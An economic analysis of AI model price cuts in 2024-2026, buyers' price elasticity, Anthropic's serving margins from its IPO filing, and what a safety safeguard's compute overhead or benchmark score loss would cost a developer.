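In economic theory, a careful seller is in most danger when comparable AI models sell for barely more than they cost to run. Model prices fell steeply between 2024 and 2026. Sellers may have given up profits, or the models may only have become cheaper to run. Telling which requires knowing the sellers' costs, and Anthropic published some of its own in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Most of the evidence concerns business customers, though Anthropic's accounts also include its chatbot subscriptions.

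### Prices before 2026

The most quoted figure comes from Stanford's AI Index. The price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. According to Libnanews, "as good" means a score of 64.8 percent on one benchmark, and the $0.07 price was for a small Google model. Prices for the best available models fell more slowly. *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* assumes four input tokens for every output token and puts the price per million tokens at $36 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $4 for its successor, GPT-4o, seventeen months later, a fall of about 79 percent a year.

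Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, dates a change in the price trend to May 2024. That month OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek entered the market with DeepSeek-V2 at $0.14. OpenAI soon followed with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, at $0.15. Du thinks that technology drove prices down before this Chinese price war and that competition drove them down faster afterwards.

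The evidence for the date is a Chow test, which compares one price trend for the whole period with separate trends before and after a chosen date. Du tried each possible date and picked the one with the largest test statistic, 5.74, for which the paper gives a p-value of 0.005. That p-value would be right if the date had been chosen in advance, but the 5 percent threshold for a date found by searching is about 5.9 in standard tables, so the result falls just short. The test also uses only 60 prices, from models of very different sizes, and a growing number of small, cheap models could produce a similar break. Du's finding that productivity rose fastest in 2024 doesn't settle the cause either, because the measure compares a model's quality with its price, and a seller that cut prices by giving up profit would appear more productive.

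DeepSeek again undercut its competitors in early 2025, charging $0.55 per million input tokens for its reasoning model R1 when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du infers that o1's price reflected market power, because nobody could profitably sell reasoning at R1's price if it were inherently expensive to provide. This is plausible, though DeepSeek may have had a more efficient design or accepted a loss. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini at $1.10 in January, but priced its large GPT-4.5 at $75 in February. Du estimates that prices for the cheapest class of models halved about every 13 months over the whole period, and finds no clear trend for the most expensive class.

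Sellers of the same open-weight model can charge very different prices, even though competition should be strongest between identical products. In late 2024, according to *Prices Tumble*, SambaNova charged $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, while DeepInfra charged $2.70 for either. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would have cost $7.00 at SambaNova and $3.24 at DeepInfra. SambaNova ran the model faster on specialized chips and evidently expected some customers to pay about twice as much for the speed.

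### More sellers, but still few

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of sellers' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and two equal sellers score 5,000. Du calculates that the index for model access fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly equivalent to going from 2.2 equal sellers to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, and DeepSeek reached 13 percent within 18 months.

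Du had no sales volumes and estimated market shares from proxies, so these numbers are rough. More than half of the decline came before the second quarter of 2024, too early for the Chinese price war to have caused it. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, using 2,500 as the threshold for high concentration, but American merger guidelines have set that threshold at 1,800 since 2023. Profits are also hard to infer from the index, because they depend on how similar the models are as well as on the number of sellers.

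### The cuts of 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, with Sol as the largest and Luna as the smallest. On July 30 it cut Luna's price by 80 percent. The table shows what the same job, with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, costs at the list prices in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

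| Date in 2026 | Change | Cost of the job before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.20 | $0.44 |
| August 21 | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $11.00 | $8.00 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol succeeds GPT-5.6 Sol | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna succeeds GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.44 | $0.20 |
| September 22 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds Opus 5 | $10.00 | $8.00 |
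| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 succeeds Fable 5.1 | $20.00 | $16.00 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds GPT-6 Astra | $20.00 | $16.00 |
| December 1 (scheduled) | Google ends its introductory price for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $4.00 | $8.00 |

On September 22, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within hours of each other, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost exactly half as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The two were probably not equally good. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a dud in performance. A week later OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which he found comparable to OpenAI's flagship, Astra. The list price stayed the same, so by the end of the month OpenAI was selling a strong model at the lower price.

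Woolf thinks the companies cut prices in response to each other, with cheap open-weight models adding to the pressure. He notes that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The companies gave different reasons, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI credited better caching and more efficient processing, Anthropic credited the efficiency of its new model, and both said they were passing the savings on. Both explanations can be true, because efficiency can lower costs while competition pushes companies to pass on the savings rather than keep them.

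Google's scheduled price increase suggests that a low launch price may be a temporary discount to attract new customers, as the theory of switching costs predicts, rather than a sign of a thin profit margin.

Models with the same list price can also differ widely in what they cost to use. Sellers charge less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed earlier in the conversation. Coding agents use a lot of it because they send the whole conversation again at every step. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both list at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but a million cached tokens cost $0.20 with Fable and $0.40 with Astra. For an agent that uses 10 million cached tokens, 200,000 new ones and 100,000 tokens of output, the bill is $7.60 with Fable and $9.60 with Astra, or 26 percent more, before the cost of any added safeguard.

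### How buyers reacted

Businesses were already moving work to cheaper models before the largest price cuts. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek's share of AI usage on Vercel, a platform that gives software developers access to many models, rose from 1 percent in April 2026 to 17 percent in May. Detail, a startup that finds software bugs, moved 90 percent of its work from Claude and Google's Gemini to its own models and GLM, a Chinese model family. Lindy, which sells an AI executive assistant, found that DeepSeek handled email and calendars as well as Anthropic's Sonnet at a tenth of the cost. Its 25 employees built extensive software to test this before switching, and they kept a more advanced Anthropic model for writing code.

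Other firms bought routing tools, which send easy work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one. Executives who use them claim savings of up to 95 percent on some tasks. If a firm sends 90 percent of its work to a model that costs a tenth as much, its bill falls by 81 percent, but the expensive model still accounts for more than half of the smaller bill. A cheap rival can therefore take most of the tokens but a much smaller share of the revenue.

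Vercel's customers are mostly developers, and Chinese models look far less important among businesses in general. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes data from the corporate spending platform Ramp, in which only 3.6 percent of firms used open-source or Chinese models. Ramp counts firms and Vercel counts usage, so the figures are compatible, but Vercel's larger figure describes buyers who switch models unusually readily.

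Ramp's customers mostly saved money without leaving the American developers. The average price they paid fell by 41 percent between March and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, partly because of price cuts and partly because firms chose smaller models. The most advanced models' share of usage dropped from about 53 to 45 percent in roughly a month. Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that a different index, from the data firm Silicon Data, fell by nearly a quarter between mid-July and August.

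Most of these buyers were responding to savings of half or more. A firm that rewrites its software to pay a tenth of the price might not do so to save 3 percent. Routing could change that, since a tool that already compares models can switch over a small price difference with almost no effort, provided that it treats the models as equally good. Studies that estimate demand from actual price changes are better evidence on small differences than these anecdotes.

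### What Anthropic keeps from each dollar

Anthropic's prospectus has the best figures on the profit from serving a model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from it that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After also subtracting fees to sales partners and marketing spending, which includes the cost of providing Claude for free, it kept 66 cents.

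Outside estimates had been much lower. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) used data on computing to estimate a margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. Margins are hard to estimate from outside partly because a developer uses the same chips to serve customers and to do research. Anthropic's total computing bill came to 55 percent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and an outsider who assigns too much of that bill to customers will underestimate the margin.

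The 85 percent figure is an average over all products, and a cheap small model may earn far less than an expensive large one. The data also end in June, before the deepest price cuts. Anthropic said that it preserved its margins when it cut prices in September, but its third-quarter figures don't include a comparable serving margin to confirm this. Its adjusted operating margin, which counts research as well as serving, fell from 19 to 15 percent in that quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic attributed its return to an operating loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and did not mention lower prices.

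No equally good figure exists for OpenAI, whose filing is still confidential. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked audited accounts for 2025 that show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The costs include both answering customers' requests and building new models, so OpenAI may have earned a good profit on each request despite the overall loss.

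### From extra computing to a higher price

A safeguard that uses 3 percent more computing doesn't make a model 3 percent more expensive to sell, because computing is only part of the price. If serving costs are a share s of the price and the safeguard adds a fraction h to them, the seller can keep the same profit in dollars by raising the price by

s × h

When serving costs are 40 percent of the price, a 3 percent overhead on those costs equals 1.2 percent of the price, or about 19 cents on a job priced at $16.

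| Serving cost as a share of the price | Price rise for 3% more computing | For 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Anthropic, first half of 2026) | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 40% (example) | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 56% (implied by PitchBook's estimate) | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| 88% (Anthropic, first half of 2025) | 2.6% | 8.8% |

The same safeguard would have taken about six times as large a share of Anthropic's revenue in early 2025 as a year later. Based on the accounts for the first half of 2026, a 3 percent overhead would have cost $71 million. A company that insisted on the same percentage margin would raise its price by the full 3 percent. The safeguard wouldn't require an increase that large, and the company would be choosing to earn more dollars per request.

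When a developer cuts prices and its costs don't fall as well, a safety overhead takes up a larger share of the price. Suppose that serving GPT-5.6 Luna had cost 15 percent of its original price. An 80 percent price cut would have raised that share to 75 percent, and a safety overhead of 3 percent of the serving cost would have been 2.25 percent of the new price. When GPT-6 Luna halved the price again, OpenAI would have been selling below cost unless the newer model was cheaper to run. Nobody outside the company knows whether it was, but a small safety cost is most likely to be a large part of the profit on the smallest models.

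### What the size of the cuts shows

A general fall in prices, however fast, is little evidence of how customers respond to a price gap between two sellers. A 1.2 percent surcharge looks small next to cuts of 50 or 80 percent, and at the pace of Ramp's average from March to September, buyers' costs fell by 1.2 percent about every four days. But rivals' prices fall too, so a customer comparing two models today still finds one of them 1.2 percent more expensive.

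Some price gaps have lasted. In early September, Ramp's customers paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens to Anthropic and 48 cents to OpenAI, and Anthropic's average had been nearly double OpenAI's all year. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A seller of an interchangeable product could not have charged that much more and grown that fast. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic's customers choose larger models, and a model with a higher price per token may need fewer tokens for the same task. Even so, in tests that Realtid cites, Luna at its highest setting performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 Flash but cost slightly less than twice as much per task, even after Luna's price cut.

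Anthropic's advantage may not last. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that OpenAI was taking a growing share of tokens by charging less. Anthropic's growth also slowed in that quarter, and thezvi blames the quality of its models compared with its rivals'. If he is right, customers were reacting to performance at least as much as to price.

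Developers change list prices in steps of 20, 50 or 80 percent and settle on round numbers, which suggests that they don't compete over differences of one percent. They do sometimes match each other closely, which can be read as evidence that they fight over every percent. OpenAI priced GPT-4o-mini within a cent of DeepSeek-V2 in 2024, and it matched the new price of Fable 5.2 within eight days in November 2026. But passing on a 1.2 percent cost would raise an $8 price only to about $8.10. If so small a difference moved many customers, a company with an 85 percent margin could win them at any time by charging $7.90, and none of the cuts in Woolf's timeline is anywhere near that small.

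The developers' behaviour therefore suggests that they compete fiercely over large price differences and mostly ignore very small ones. They may be wrong about their customers, and round prices are partly a habit. But Anthropic could have paid for a 3 percent overhead in the first half of 2026 without raising any price, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition left it no choice. The same overhead would take more than half the profit of a host that sells someone else's open-weight model at a 5 percent margin.

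### When chips are scarce

AI developers faced shortages of computing in 2026, which in theory hold prices above cost. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. That may help explain why it kept a price well above OpenAI's. OpenAI considered itself less constrained. According to the Hindustan Times article, the company saw an advantage in a price war because it had secured computing at far lower prices than those available by mid-2026.

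Anthropic cut its prices even though it was short of chips. Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5, so the company could serve more work with the chips it had, and it raised customers' usage limits together with the price cut.

When a developer has no spare chips, a safeguard also reduces its sales. A 3 percent overhead would have cost Anthropic roughly $470 million of revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with $71 million for the computing. Renting extra capacity would have avoided most of this loss, even at three times the usual cost. Anthropic could also have taken the chips from research. The $71 million equals no more than 1.2 percent of what the company spent on computing for training, research and internal use in those six months, which was at least $5.9 billion. In Gan's model of the race, giving up 3 percent of research computing delayed a developer by about five days.

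The shortage may end within a few years. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of computing, according to The Tribune, and must pay for much of it whether or not it has customers. The company warns that its margins may shrink if the new chips arrive before the revenue does. If some of those chips sat idle, the extra computing for a safeguard would cost Anthropic almost nothing. But its rivals might also have idle chips, which they could use to serve any customers who left Anthropic.

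## How business buyers respond to small differences in price

A rival with spare chips can take business from a careful developer only if customers switch when the careful developer's price goes up. For businesses that buy through an API, the most direct estimate of this response comes from the December 2025 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, in which Demirer and colleagues found that a 1 percent higher price goes with about 1.1 percent less use. With an elasticity that low, a small safety cost would hurt a seller in this market slightly but would be far from decisive. However, the estimate has several weaknesses, some of which suggest that buyers are more sensitive to price than it implies.

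The economists collected prices and token counts for several hundred models from OpenRouter's public pages, with complete daily figures from January 2025 onward. They also had daily usage records for each business customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure processed about as many tokens in one quarter of 2025 as OpenRouter did in the whole year. But OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so the Azure records are poor evidence of how firms choose between developers.

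A 2026 version of the study, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses only the OpenRouter data. Its abstract repeats the findings on prices and turnover but leaves out the elasticity, which the 2025 abstract called preliminary.

### Comparing hosts of the same model

Better models cost more and also attract more users, so a simple comparison of prices and use would be misleading. Demirer and colleagues instead compare companies that host the same open-weight model. Closed models don't allow this, because the few companies that sell the same one nearly always charge the same price. The equation is roughly

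log(tokens) = −e × log(price) + speed, delay and text length + fixed effects

where e is the elasticity. The fixed effects remove whatever makes one host's version of a model lastingly more popular than another's, and whatever changes demand for the model everywhere on a particular day.

Suppose two hosts each process 100 million tokens of a model on Monday. On Tuesday the model becomes more popular, and one host raises its price by 10 percent. If that host processes 108 million tokens and the other 120 million, the first has 10 percent less than it would have had at the old price, which is an elasticity of 1.1. (Some of the 120 million may come from customers who left the first host, in which case the comparison overstates its loss.)

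The estimate from 32,539 daily observations is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so values from about 0.7 to 1.5 are plausible. This is surprisingly low for hosts that all run the same model. Bertrand's theory predicts that a host charging 1 percent more than its rivals would lose every customer. Differences between the hosts' services partly explain the low estimate. About 14 percent of hosts run a model more than five times as fast as that model's slowest host.

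Some of the measured response may also come from OpenRouter's routing algorithm, which takes price into account when customers don't choose a host themselves. The customers' own response could then be weaker than 1.11. The estimate could also be too low, because a host that raises its price when it is busy, or cuts it after losing customers, makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully eliminate this problem.

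### What a price rise of 3 percent would cost

The equation assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price, so a seller that raises its price by a fraction p keeps

(1 + p)^(−e)

of its use. With an elasticity of 1.11, a 3 percent price rise costs it 3.2 percent of its use. To lose half, it would need an elasticity of about 23. The rougher figure of 17 used so far assumes that each extra percent on the price drives away the same number of customers, however few remain.

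| Elasticity | Price up 0.45% | Price up 3% | Price up 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 (estimate) | 0.5% of use lost | 3.2% | 10% |
| 1.5 (upper end of the plausible range) | 0.7% | 4.3% | 13% |
| 7.3 (half lost at 10%) | 3.2% | 19% | 50% |
| 23.4 (half lost at 3%) | 10% | 50% | 89% |

The first column shows the price rise that would have covered a 3 percent computing overhead for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

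When a seller raises its price, its revenue also falls by less than its customers' use. A seller that charges 3 percent more and sells 3.2 percent fewer tokens takes in only 0.3 percent less money. Elasticity can be close to 1 even if no customers leave. A firm that has a fixed AI budget and stays with its supplier will buy about 3 percent less when the price rises by 3 percent. Such budgets are common enough to matter. *Cheaper AI is better* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited its employees' use.

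Profit margins offer a rough check on elasticity. If a seller has chosen its most profitable price, the elasticity should equal price divided by profit per unit. Anthropic's 85 percent serving margin would then imply an elasticity of about 1.2, while an elasticity of 23 would imply a margin of about 4 percent. But Anthropic's shortage of chips may also have kept its prices high, so the margin alone doesn't prove that its customers were loyal.

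The same check casts some doubt on the estimate for hosts. At an elasticity of 1.11, the most profitable price would leave a host with 90 cents of every dollar after running costs, and almost no host earns that much on a model that competitors can download for free. Either hosts keep prices low now to build a customer base, or buyers respond more strongly over months than they do from day to day.

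### Why use varies so little with price across models

OpenRouter's own figure is far lower. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and a16z of more than 100 trillion tokens, compares different models and finds that a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. If this showed how buyers react to a price change, a seller could raise its price by 3 percent and lose about 0.2 percent of its business.

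Comparing usage of cheap and expensive models can hide the effect of price, because the models differ in much more than price. Suppose a simple model costs $1 per million tokens, a very good one costs $10, and customers use them equally. Price would seem to have no effect. But the good model's customers accept the higher price because of its quality, and some of them might leave if the price rose to $11.

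Demirer and colleagues' estimates show how large this error can be. They found an elasticity of 0.55 when they compared all open-weight models without controlling for which model each host sold, and 1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model. The second comparison is much more relevant to a developer deciding whether it can afford a safeguard, because the safeguard would change the model's price but not its quality.

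### Cheaper open-weight models

Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet for most of 2025 customers on OpenRouter used them for a minority of their tokens. The 2025 paper is inconsistent about the size of that minority. Its introduction puts the open models' share consistently below 30 percent, but a later section describes a rise from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then a fall back to 25 percent by December. The later section is probably right, since it describes the weekly data and the introduction also mentions a rise until August. Aubakirova and colleagues put the share at about a third in late 2025.

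Closed models kept many customers even though open models with equal scores were much cheaper, so buyers did not treat the two as interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the scores may miss important differences in ability, or that buyers may trust open models less because of privacy concerns, weaker brands or a lack of customer support. In either case, a closed developer that already charged ten times as much as an open rival was unlikely to lose most of its customers by raising its price by 3 percent.

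A very large saving can still move buyers. According to a Citi note cited by Khaleej Times, open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 34 percent in January 2026 to 65 percent in June. DeepSeek in particular gained users over that period. The cheapest Chinese models then cost 18 cents per million tokens, compared with an average of $4 for the top models. Large companies mostly held back because of security concerns. The open models were also improving, so price was not the only thing that changed.

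A closed developer that raises its price probably risks losing more customers to other closed developers than to open ones. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk 2026), a student paper from New York University, estimates where buyers go when a price rises. It covers the 27 weeks from late August 2025 and groups each developer's models into flagship, balanced and cheap products. When the price of one closed product rises by 10 percent, use of another closed product rises by about 1.3 percent on average, and use of an open one by less than 0.1 percent. Demirer and colleagues counted only ten developers of closed models on OpenRouter throughout the last eight months of 2025, so if all ten had adopted a safeguard together, few customers would have gone elsewhere. But Lisk's data end in February 2026, before most of the move to open models.

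### How rarely closed models change price

The ideal test would be for a closed developer to raise its price by 3 percent while its rivals kept theirs the same. This almost never happens. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models changed price in 1.8 percent of weeks, compared with 5.5 percent for open ones. Weighted by use, the figures were 0.9 and 10.5 percent. At 0.9 percent, a heavily used closed model would change price about once every two years, and few models stay popular that long.

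The price war of 2026 didn't alter this pattern much. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the prices of 421 models every day from August 22 to November 19 and counted 732 changes. Open-weight models accounted for 97 percent of the changes, and only 6 percent of closed models changed price. Developers of closed models mostly cut prices by releasing a new model at a lower price, so quality changed along with price.

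The median price change was 21 percent, and only 28 percent of changes were below 10 percent. Applying an elasticity from changes like these to a 3 percent surcharge assumes that buyers react proportionally to small differences. They may ignore a 3 percent difference because checking a new supplier costs more than they would save. In that case, the true loss would be smaller than the table shows.

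Lisk also had few price changes to work with. Changes in individual models' prices over time made up only 0.02 percent of the price variation in the data, so the paper groups models into broader products. A group's average price changes more often, but it also falls when customers switch to a cheaper model in the group, even if no list price has changed. Lisk therefore uses only the price movements that can be predicted from the number and quality of competing products. This method assumes that developers don't time their releases to follow demand, which is doubtful.

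The resulting elasticity is 0.78, or 1.10 if Lisk assumes fewer potential customers outside the platform. An elasticity below 1 is hard to believe in the long run. A seller facing one could raise its price, process fewer tokens and still take in more money, so it would have no reason to keep its price where it was.

A temporary discount in 2026 provides better evidence about closed models. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, OpenAI offered large discounts on two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, from July 27 to August 14. Daily use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level, and daily use of Luna rose to 13.8 times. Use of the larger Sol, which stayed at full price, rose only 10 percent, so general growth explains little of the increase.

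If the discount on Luna was 80 percent, the same as OpenAI's cut to its list price on July 30, the elasticity was about 1.6. If the discount was 50 percent, the elasticity was 3.8. Both figures are above the estimate for hosts, and the true response to price may be lower because the offer also brought the models publicity. But if the elasticity had been 23, a discount of about 11 percent would have produced Luna's entire increase.

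OpenRouter also found that most of the share OpenAI gained came from other developers, and that nearly a third of the users who tried a discounted model kept using it. Customers on this platform evidently switch developers for a large saving, and a price difference that lasts less than three weeks can still affect their choices after it ends.

### One main model, often replaced

A business that already uses several models can easily move work between them. In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to just under 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these firms still did over 90 percent of their work with a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mainly trying out alternatives, although a substantial number used a second model for at least 15 percent of their work.

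Customers on OpenRouter spread their use more widely than those on Azure. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, had access to anonymized records of millions of OpenRouter accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. The average account used more than five models, and 70 percent used at least two providers. The model count exaggerates how many models customers use at one time, because each new version counts separately. A Claude customer who upgraded four times would appear to have used five models. The Azure records can instead undercount the developers a firm uses, because a firm that used OpenAI's models there and bought Claude from another supplier would appear to use only one.

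Even a firm that relies on one model may replace it often. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of use, and none of them existed that February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. Switching costs can't be very high for these customers, at least when a new model offers a clear improvement.

Much of that switching, however, was between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Firms also moved to more capable models as prices fell, so the average price they paid per token stayed about the same, according to a passage from the 2026 version of the Demirer study quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

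The launch of Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 tested customer loyalty more directly. xAI heavily subsidized this programming model and made it free in some coding apps. Within a week it accounted for a large share of OpenRouter's tokens, but use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading programming model at the time, continued on its earlier trend. Most of Grok's use was apparently work that customers would not otherwise have given to a model. Demirer and colleagues compared only the days before and after the launch, so something else may have supported demand for Claude, but their comparison would have shown a large loss of its existing customers.

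### Slow buyers and fast software

The elasticity of 1.11 comes from day-to-day changes, but a company may need months to test and approve a new supplier. Suppose customers who account for 3.2 percent of a seller's remaining business review their contracts each week, and all of them leave because a rival is 3 percent cheaper. A study of the first week would find an elasticity of 1.11, but after a year the seller would have lost 82 percent of its business.

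The comparison that produced the elasticity of 1.08 is some evidence against this. It includes price differences between hosts that lasted for months, and if customers had been leaving the more expensive hosts week after week, those hosts should have had far less use than the estimate implies. But the more expensive hosts may have been more reliable in ways the data don't cover, which would have kept price-sensitive customers. Anthropic's sales also didn't collapse, even though its average price per token was nearly double OpenAI's for most of 2026.

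OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most businesses. Borri and colleagues estimate that the platform handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens, and many of its customers are young software companies. The data company YipitData found that the average price paid on OpenRouter fell by 44 percent in the second half of 2025, compared with about 20 percent at the large cloud providers. Both declines came from customers switching to cheaper models, so OpenRouter's larger decline suggests that its customers were more willing to switch.

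The price war may have changed buyers' habits since then. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that spending rose 7.6-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026, while the average price per token fell 83 percent. It also gives a price elasticity of 5.5 for the second quarter and 1.2 for the fourth. These figures cover the whole platform during a year of very fast growth and include new customers and new kinds of work, so the 5.5 is not evidence that a single seller would lose 15 percent of its use by charging 3 percent more than its rivals.

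Routing software is a stronger reason to expect buyers to become more sensitive to price. Suppose 10 percent of a seller's usage comes through software that always picks the cheapest of several equally good models, and the other customers respond with an elasticity of 1.11. If the seller raised its price by 3 percent, it would lose about 13 percent of its usage, compared with 3.2 percent without the software. It would lose half if just under half of its usage came through such software.

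The routers that Hindustan Times describes mostly sort tasks by difficulty instead, which saves many times more than 3 percent. OpenRouter customers normally choose the model themselves and let the software choose at most the host. Companies that host open-weight models therefore already face automatic price comparison, but developers of closed models will face it only when customers let software decide whether a rival's model is just as good.

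## How much benchmark scores decide what businesses buy

Managers with dozens of models to choose from, and software that chooses between rival models, need some measure of quality, and benchmark scores are the easiest to find. If business customers follow these scores closely, a safeguard that lowers a model's scores by one or two points could drive away API customers who would have ignored a 3 percent surcharge.

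A company may pick a few models from a leaderboard and test them on its own work, in which case the public score only affects which models get a trial. Lindy tested DeepSeek on email and calendars before switching to it, and after a test like that the public score hardly matters. A company in a hurry may instead buy whichever model ranks first, or set up a router to send its work to that model.

The company Artificial Analysis publishes a prominent leaderboard, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into a single score out of 100. In Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), a recorded talk, one of the company's founders says it helps millions of users choose between AI products, and that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had just cited it when they launched new models. Artificial Analysis also sells subscriptions and launch support to AI developers, so it has an interest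 in appearing influential. Developers evidently think good scores help them sell, but their citations don't show how many buyers act on the scores.

### Scores with the safeguards on

Safety measures can lower a model's benchmark score either through training that makes the model less capable or through a filter that leaves the model unchanged. A filter lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. API customers got a refusal unless they turned on the option to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

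The testing company Vals AI scored these prompts in two ways, first with the fallback on and then with refusals counted as failures. Fable 5's score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent and its rank from 2nd to 94th. A buyer who looked only at the overall index would hardly have noticed the safeguard, even though it would have made the model nearly useless to a biology company that left the fallback off.

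Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Fable 5 "with fallback", which means that Opus 4.8 answered the questions a filter flagged and that its answers count towards Fable 5's score. This happened in about 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions. Fable 5 still came first with 64.9 points, about 5 ahead of the best model from any other company. Opus 4.8 scored only a few points lower overall, so if the gap was no larger on the flagged tasks, the fallback lowered Fable 5's score by a fraction of a point. If every flagged task had counted as a failure, Fable 5 could have lost around 5 points, or its whole lead. The same filter can therefore lower a score slightly or substantially, depending on what happens after it flags a prompt.

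Artificial Analysis also lists the newer Claude Opus 5.5 "with fallback". The label presumably means the same thing, though the backup model and the share of diverted tasks may differ. Anthropic had already narrowed the filter for the previous model, Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology and chemistry questions do not trigger that model's fallback, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those areas. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says blocked questions may lower a model's score but the effect is "not material".

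Some tests reward caution. AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5 percent of the index, gives a model no credit for an office task if it breaks even one of certain conditions. A safeguard that prevents such mistakes could raise the score, though customers would want that safeguard anyway.

A safety policy can also keep a model off a leaderboard. Anthropic required every user of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, refused to let its secret questions be stored under that rule, so it did not run its verified tests on the model. A company that based its shortlist on those results would not have seen Fable 5.

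### What one point is worth

The best available estimate of what a point is worth comes from Demirer and colleagues, who compared the prices of 152 models in late 2025 with their scores on the Intelligence Index. Their equation is

log(price) = a + b × score + other features of the model

With no other features included, b is 0.039, so a score one point higher goes with a price about 4 percent higher. Adding other features gives estimates between 3 and 5 percent. The table combines each estimate with the price elasticity of 1.11 to roughly estimate how much business a developer might lose if its score were lower and its price stayed the same.

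| Features held constant | Price difference per point | Use lost after a 2-point drop | Drop that would halve use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 8% | 16 points |
| Open or closed, reasoning, length of text it can handle | 2.9% | 6% | 22 points |
| The same, plus the model's age | 4.1% | 9% | 16 points |
| The same, plus its developer | 5.3% | 11% | 12 points |
| The same, with a separate estimate for new models | 4.8% | 10% | 13 points |

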